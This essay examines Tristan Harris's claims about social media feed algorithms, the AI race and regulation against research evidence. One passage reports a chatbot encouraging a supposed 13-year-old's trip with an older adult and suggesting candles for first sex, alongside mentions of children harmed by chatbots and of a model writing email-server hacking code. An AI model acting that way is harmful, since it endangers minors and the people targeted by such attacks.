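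A much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram shows why a company might accept this. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, and on Instagram some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. This is good evidence for the incentive behind the race to the bottom, since a company that gave up ranking while its rivals kept it would lose attention to them. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less abuse but more political material and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

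Companies can sometimes lose users' attention without losing revenue. Facebook said that changes to its feed in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, but its revenue kept growing. In 2018 the company began to favour posts likely to start conversations among friends. Harris told Wiblin that European political parties soon noticed that their divisive posts were reaching more people. The documents Haugen leaked support him. One Polish party had told Facebook that the change led it to shift from equal amounts of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative.

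### Do users want what the algorithm selects?

People who click on angry posts may like them. Harris used the donuts to argue that clicks are poor evidence of what people want, and he also gave Wiblin the example of drivers who stare at a car crash.

Milli and colleagues tested this by asking participants whether they wanted to see each tweet. Overall, people preferred the algorithm's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological set by 0.18. Both differences are small, but the second supports Harris because the algorithm was choosing political tweets that users wanted less. The researchers then ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but the feed contained more tweets from the reader's own side. Ranking tweets this way could therefore worsen the separate realities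 that Harris considers the greater danger.

Harris told Wiblin that a teenager who deletes Instagram risks being left out because her friends are still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average answer was $59 if everyone else stayed, but students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave. Judged by the first figure alone, TikTok would seem to make students better off.

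Users still have some control. Wiblin had blocked his own feeds and now visited the pages of writers he wanted to read. Harris liked the method but compared it to living near a nuclear plant and having to buy your own hazmat suit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. That is a lot of unwanted scrolling, but people would probably defend the other 69 per cent of their use.

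### Does it change their attitudes?

The 2020 election studies are the main evidence against Harris here. Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect of chronological feeds on polarisation or political knowledge. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment that cut the number of posts about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had planned to test, and they could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

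Meta made emergency changes to its feeds around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that users saw markedly less untrustworthy news while the changes were in force. Harris told Wiblin at the time that Facebook was doing some of its hardest "clamping down". The ordinary feed in these studies included those changes, so the studies may understate the algorithm's effect in a normal month.

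Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) got a different result by directly changing which posts people saw. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, they ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic acts, then moved them down some people's feeds and up other people's. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

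A two-point shift in ten days is small but fast. If people's answers have a typical standard deviation of 20 points, the shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which Nyhan and colleagues could have missed. The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but not how long the change lasts or whether X's algorithm adds enough of those posts to matter.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. But their dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

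People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, showed no comparable shift. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was switched off. This suggests another reason the 2020 studies found so little. They removed the algorithm from people who had used it for years, which may have been too late to undo its effects.

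Harris's largest claim, that social media is breaking down a society's shared reality, goes well beyond these results. In a trial with about 35,000 participants, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid Facebook and Instagram users to leave for six weeks before the 2020 election and found little or no effect on polarisation. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that between 1996 and 2016, polarisation in the United States grew most among older people, who used the internet least, so social media can't have been the main direct cause of that growth.

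It may have had indirect effects that trials like these would miss. A volunteer who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it, reads newspapers that compete for clicks and votes for politicians who write posts to suit the algorithm. The Polish party's negative posts, for example, would have changed the campaign even for voters who had never opened an account.

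## How much of the argument passed into "The AI Dilemma" and later campaigns?

On 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model, Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The AI Dilemma". They had also given it to officials and journalists in New York and Washington. The Center for Humane Technology then moved most of its work from social media to AI. Schmachtenberger took no part in the talk and neither speaker named him, but regular listeners to his interviews would have recognised much of it.

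### The talk and its three rules

Harris and Raskin described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. Harris had already called its feeds AI in 2018. They now called the feeds "curation AI" and the new systems that generate text and pictures "creation AI". In their view, humanity lost the first encounter. Elections, journalism and teenage friendships already depended on the platforms by the time people agreed about the harm, and that dependence made the platforms hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin wanted rules for creation AI before society became as dependent on it.

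Raskin set out three rules of technology. The first is that anyone who invents a technology uncovers "a new class of responsibility". Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, for example, until cheap cameras went on sale. The second is that "if that technology confers power, it will start a race", and the third is that without coordination "the race will end in tragedy". The third rule is too strong. Makers of solar panels have raced to cut their prices for decades, mostly to the public's benefit. A race does harm when it creates externalities, and Harris and Schmachtenberger had included externalities in their argument in 2018.

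Harris and Raskin described a race to get AI to as many people as possible. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Harris said, and ChatGPT took two months. Snapchat had just added a chatbot based on ChatGPT because it feared losing users to rivals that did. Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years older. The chatbot said the trip sounded fun. When he mentioned having sex for the first time, it advised waiting until ready but also suggested candles. He predicted a "race to intimacy", in which companies compete to become each user's closest companion. Three years later Harris said on The Great Simplification that the Center had advised on several cases of children harmed by chatbots, including a 14-year-old who took his own life.

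Harris and Raskin proposed modest remedies. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models while research continued, and to show that a model was safe before selling it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. They also suggested that developers check who receives a model and pay for the damage if it leaks. Facebook had recently offered a model to researchers, and somebody leaked it online within days.

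### A disputed statistic

Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. He asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds.

The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 replied and 162 answered the question Harris used. In a New York Times essay later that March, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the number of researchers as more than 700. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was among the critics who objected that the claim was based on far fewer responses.

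The small number of answers matters less than it seems. AI Impacts put different questions to randomly chosen groups, and with 162 answers the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way. The 17 per cent response rate is more worrying, since people who fear AI may have been keener to take part. The question covered "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind, and its median answer was lower, at 5 per cent. A broader danger can't be less likely than a narrower one, so many of these researchers were probably guessing, whereas aircraft engineers have crash records to work from.

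AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Harris was therefore roughly right about what researchers say in such surveys, but their answers are weak evidence of the real odds.

Critics also questioned the claim that large models suddenly gain abilities, such as arithmetic, that nobody can predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps appear because tests mark answers only as right or wrong, and that progress looks smoother when a test gives partial credit. This weakens the claim about suddenness, but companies may still release a model before they know everything it can do. Other parts of the talk have held up well. Raskin described a language model writing code to break into an email server, and Democracy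 Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) mentions a run of AI-driven hacks that year.

### What came from Schmachtenberger?

Harris's own statements are the best evidence. In an interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, published as a transcript by The Singju Post (2026) in April 2026, he calls Schmachtenberger a dear friend and credits him with the line that "the power of gods" requires godlike wisdom, love and prudence. He also says Schmachtenberger introduced him to Marvin Harris, an anthropologist who argued that a society's technology shapes its laws and beliefs. His example is that people who beat an ox every day can't keep believing that animals are sacred. Schmachtenberger had used almost the same example three years earlier.

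Harris gave Schmachtenberger more credit on The Great Simplification in March 2026, saying he had learned "so much" from him. He attributed to him the slogan "enlightenment or bust" and the habit of quoting the inventor Charles Kettering's maxim that a problem well stated is half solved. Harris also said he was quoting Schmachtenberger when he claimed in his 2025 TED talk that every spiritual tradition puts restraint at the centre of wisdom. But in 2023 Schmachtenberger had linked that idea to a friend, Samantha Sweetwater. They have been trading ideas for years, and the person Harris credits isn't always the one who had the idea first.

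The TED talk was called "The Narrow Path", Harris's name for a way between the chaos of giving everyone powerful AI and the dystopia of restricting it to a few. He linked this idea to Schmachtenberger's third attractor when he told Williamson that people must find "something like a third attractor, to quote Daniel Schmachtenberger, or a narrow path". He also traced the dilemma to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that if a technology let anyone destroy civilisation, only worldwide surveillance might prevent it.

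"The AI Dilemma" fairly clearly draws on Schmachtenberger's argument, though it doesn't credit him. Raskin warned that people who tackle addiction and disinformation separately will never get to "the generator functions", which is Schmachtenberger's term. Harris repeated the argument about the atomic bomb and the Bretton Woods order that Schmachtenberger had made in 2021, and said that AI is harder to contain because it doesn't depend on a scarce material like uranium. The three rules are weaker evidence of Schmachtenberger's influence. They describe a multipolar trap, but Harris says he understood the race for attention in 2013, and theorists of arms races had described the pattern decades earlier.

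People inside AI laboratories, not Schmachtenberger, prompted the talk. In January 2023 they phoned Harris and Raskin to say that the race was out of control and to ask them to alert Washington and the public. Harris said on The Great Simplification that he hadn't been following AI closely, and that he asked the caller why the people already working on AI safety weren't dealing with this. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people. The remedies also came from these conversations. Harris and Raskin said that the safety researchers they consulted wanted above all to slow public release, and that others had proposed the customer checks and the liability rule. Schmachtenberger probably influenced how they explained the problem, while people in the industry told them it was urgent and what to do about it.

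### Schmachtenberger's own account

Two months after the talk, Schmachtenberger gave his view of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argued that companies and governments mostly pursue narrow goals, such as this year's profit or an advantage over a rival, and harm other people or the natural world in doing so. Because AI makes them all better at achieving these goals, he called it "an accelerant" of the whole metacrisis. He also thought that an AI with goals of its own could be a catastrophe in itself.

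He gave mining as an example. If AI makes extraction cheaper, companies will mine deposits that weren't profitable before, and total mining will rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Hagens said that since 1990 energy efficiency had improved by 36 per cent while energy use had grown by 63 per cent. Those figures fit the paradox but don't prove it, because populations and incomes grew as well.

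AI is also unusually hard to confine to good uses. Software that searches for medicines can also search for poisons, and it makes both searches easier for everyone. Schmachtenberger added that competition favours the developers who worry least. A company that stops to study the risks reaches the market late, while a more optimistic rival earns the money to lobby against regulation.

Schmachtenberger's conclusion goes far beyond that of "The AI Dilemma". He thinks the danger lies in who is doing the research and why. He said that under capitalism and national rivalry "you cannot safely build increasingly general intelligences", and that only a group whose goal was the thriving of all life, in perpetuity, might be able to. In the talk, Harris and Raskin said they weren't there to discuss AI that outgrows human control, and they wanted research to continue.

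Schmachtenberger's test would be hard to apply. He argued that any list of measures leaves out something that matters, so a regulator would have no reliable way to tell whether a developer was serving all life. Inspectors could check whether a company had delayed a product, but the delay might not slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Harris now worries about AI being used this way. He told Williamson that AI was writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and that the industry was very close to AI that improves itself. He wants international limits on dangerous systems. When Williamson asked whether he would pause all development, Harris said that the people building AI would prefer to stop and that he would defer to them. That brings him closer to Schmachtenberger, though he still expects laws and treaties to work without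 replacing capitalism.

### The film and the Human Movement

Daniel Roher's film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as their critics. Harris appears in the film and helped behind the scenes. He said on The Great Simplification that some of the film-makers had heard the Center's podcast episode with Schmachtenberger and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. He also said that when the film turns to what people should do, about ten people answer "coordinate".

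Harris hopes the film will create common knowledge, in which people know about the danger and know that everyone else knows. His model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. He told Hagens that Soviet viewers later saw it too, and that this shared experience contributed to the arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. But the Reykjavik summit was in October 1986, before the Soviet broadcast in 1987, a date Harris gave in "The AI Dilemma". The American broadcast may still have mattered, since Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed".

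Some of his other precedents also need correcting. He says that India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty during a shooting war, but they signed it in 1960, five years before their next war. The treaty survived that war and later ones until India suspended its participation in 2025. He also says that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping signed an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty. Rivals sometimes cooperate on survival, but these examples are less binding than he suggests.

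The Center's AI Roadmap and the Human Movement are meant to turn the film's audience into a political force. When Hagens asked what policies the Center was preparing, Harris mentioned international treaties, national laws and state bills that deny AI legal personhood. The Human Movement is his name for everyone resisting what he calls the "anti-human future". He told The Singju Post's interviewer that it includes parents campaigning for phone-free schools, politicians passing AI laws and people who turn their phone screens grey. This broad definition makes the movement look large, but it includes actions that put no pressure on AI companies, such as turning a screen grey.

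A boycott might change an AI company's incentives. Harris put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at about 50 million and argued that OpenAI would notice if they left, because it has to show its investors growth. In the example of the two platforms, a boycott works like the regulator's penalty, so it has to reduce the aggressive company's payoff by more than 4. Harris concedes that the arms race would continue if customers only moved from one AI company to a slightly safer one.

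### Can shared fear stop the race?

In October 2026 Harris told Democracy Now! that the race changes as soon as "the fear of all of us losing" exceeds each racer's fear of losing to the other. Schmachtenberger had said something similar in 2023 about nuclear deterrence, where "winning equals losing".

We can test this with the two platforms, where aggression earned each company an extra 4 whatever its rival did. Suppose aggression now means racing to build AI, and each company that races adds a probability q of a disaster in which both lose L. Racing stops being worthwhile for a company when q times L is more than 4. If L is 100, a company that adds a 3 per cent risk still comes out ahead, because it gains 4 and expects to lose 3, but at 5 per cent it expects to lose 5, which is more than it gains.

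If each company adds a 3 per cent risk of disaster, Harris's condition is met, but both keep racing. Together they create a risk of about 6 per cent, so each expects to lose 6 from a disaster, more than the 4 it would lose by letting its rival get ahead. But a company that stops removes only its own 3 per cent, which reduces its expected loss by about 3, less than the 4 it would lose by falling behind. Each therefore keeps racing and ends up with about 0, when both could have had 10. Fear of disaster will stop a company only if it fears the risk it adds itself, which may be much smaller than the total risk.

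The problem is worse if the rival's racing already makes disaster likely. If the rival alone brings the risk to 90 per cent, a second company's 5 per cent risk matters only in the remaining tenth of cases. It adds half a percentage point to the total and lowers that company's expected payoff by 0.5. Racing is again the better choice, but out of fatalism. Harris says industry leaders reason this way and take the gamble because they believe someone else will if they don't. The companies may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 3, the first stops and the second takes the market.

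Fear can still make an agreement easier to enforce. With a 3 per cent risk, a company gains only 1 by racing, so a penalty above 1, rather than above 4, is enough to stop it. Harris's claim is more convincing as an argument for a treaty than as a prediction that frightened companies will stop by themselves.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese race to build superhuman AI, and that American talk of such a race could help start one. By the calculation above, a company or country that would hold back if its rival did may race if it believes what Harris has told people for years, that everyone is already racing, because its own restraint then seems pointless.

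He agrees with much of the objection. On The Great Simplification, he said that AI companies had made China a "boogeyman" to attract investment when China wasn't pursuing human-level AI, and that this sped up both sides. He blames distrust for the race between American companies too. In his account, Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, although Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned him that this would start a race. Staff who didn't trust OpenAI then left to found Anthropic.

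Harris answers by redefining winning as governing a technology better than the other side does. He says the United States beat China to social media and was weaker for it. That definition gives politicians a patriotic reason to regulate, but it keeps the rivalry, which Harris often appeals to. In 2023 he assured his audience that he wanted to "make sure we don't lose to China", and in 2026 he told Williamson that regulating social media was the way to beat China. His argument is stronger when he insists that the race isn't inevitable, because that gives each side some reason to expect restraint from the other.

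### A dropped promise and new laws

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in the autumn, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Harris and Schmachtenberger had described this reasoning since 2018, and now it came from a company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. A company that wants to keep growing has its own reasons to believe the argument, so Anthropic's use of it doesn't prove that the company had no choice.

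New laws apply to all the large developers in a market at once, which no company's promise can do. The Paypers describes two in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. From January 2027, New York will require the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such a fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue and probably far less than it could gain by getting ahead. Neither law requires developers to pause, and a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version.

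Disclosure may still help rivals keep a truce, because a published framework at least shows what a company has promised. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But no American state can audit a laboratory in China, so a truce between the United States and China would need inspections that both governments accept.
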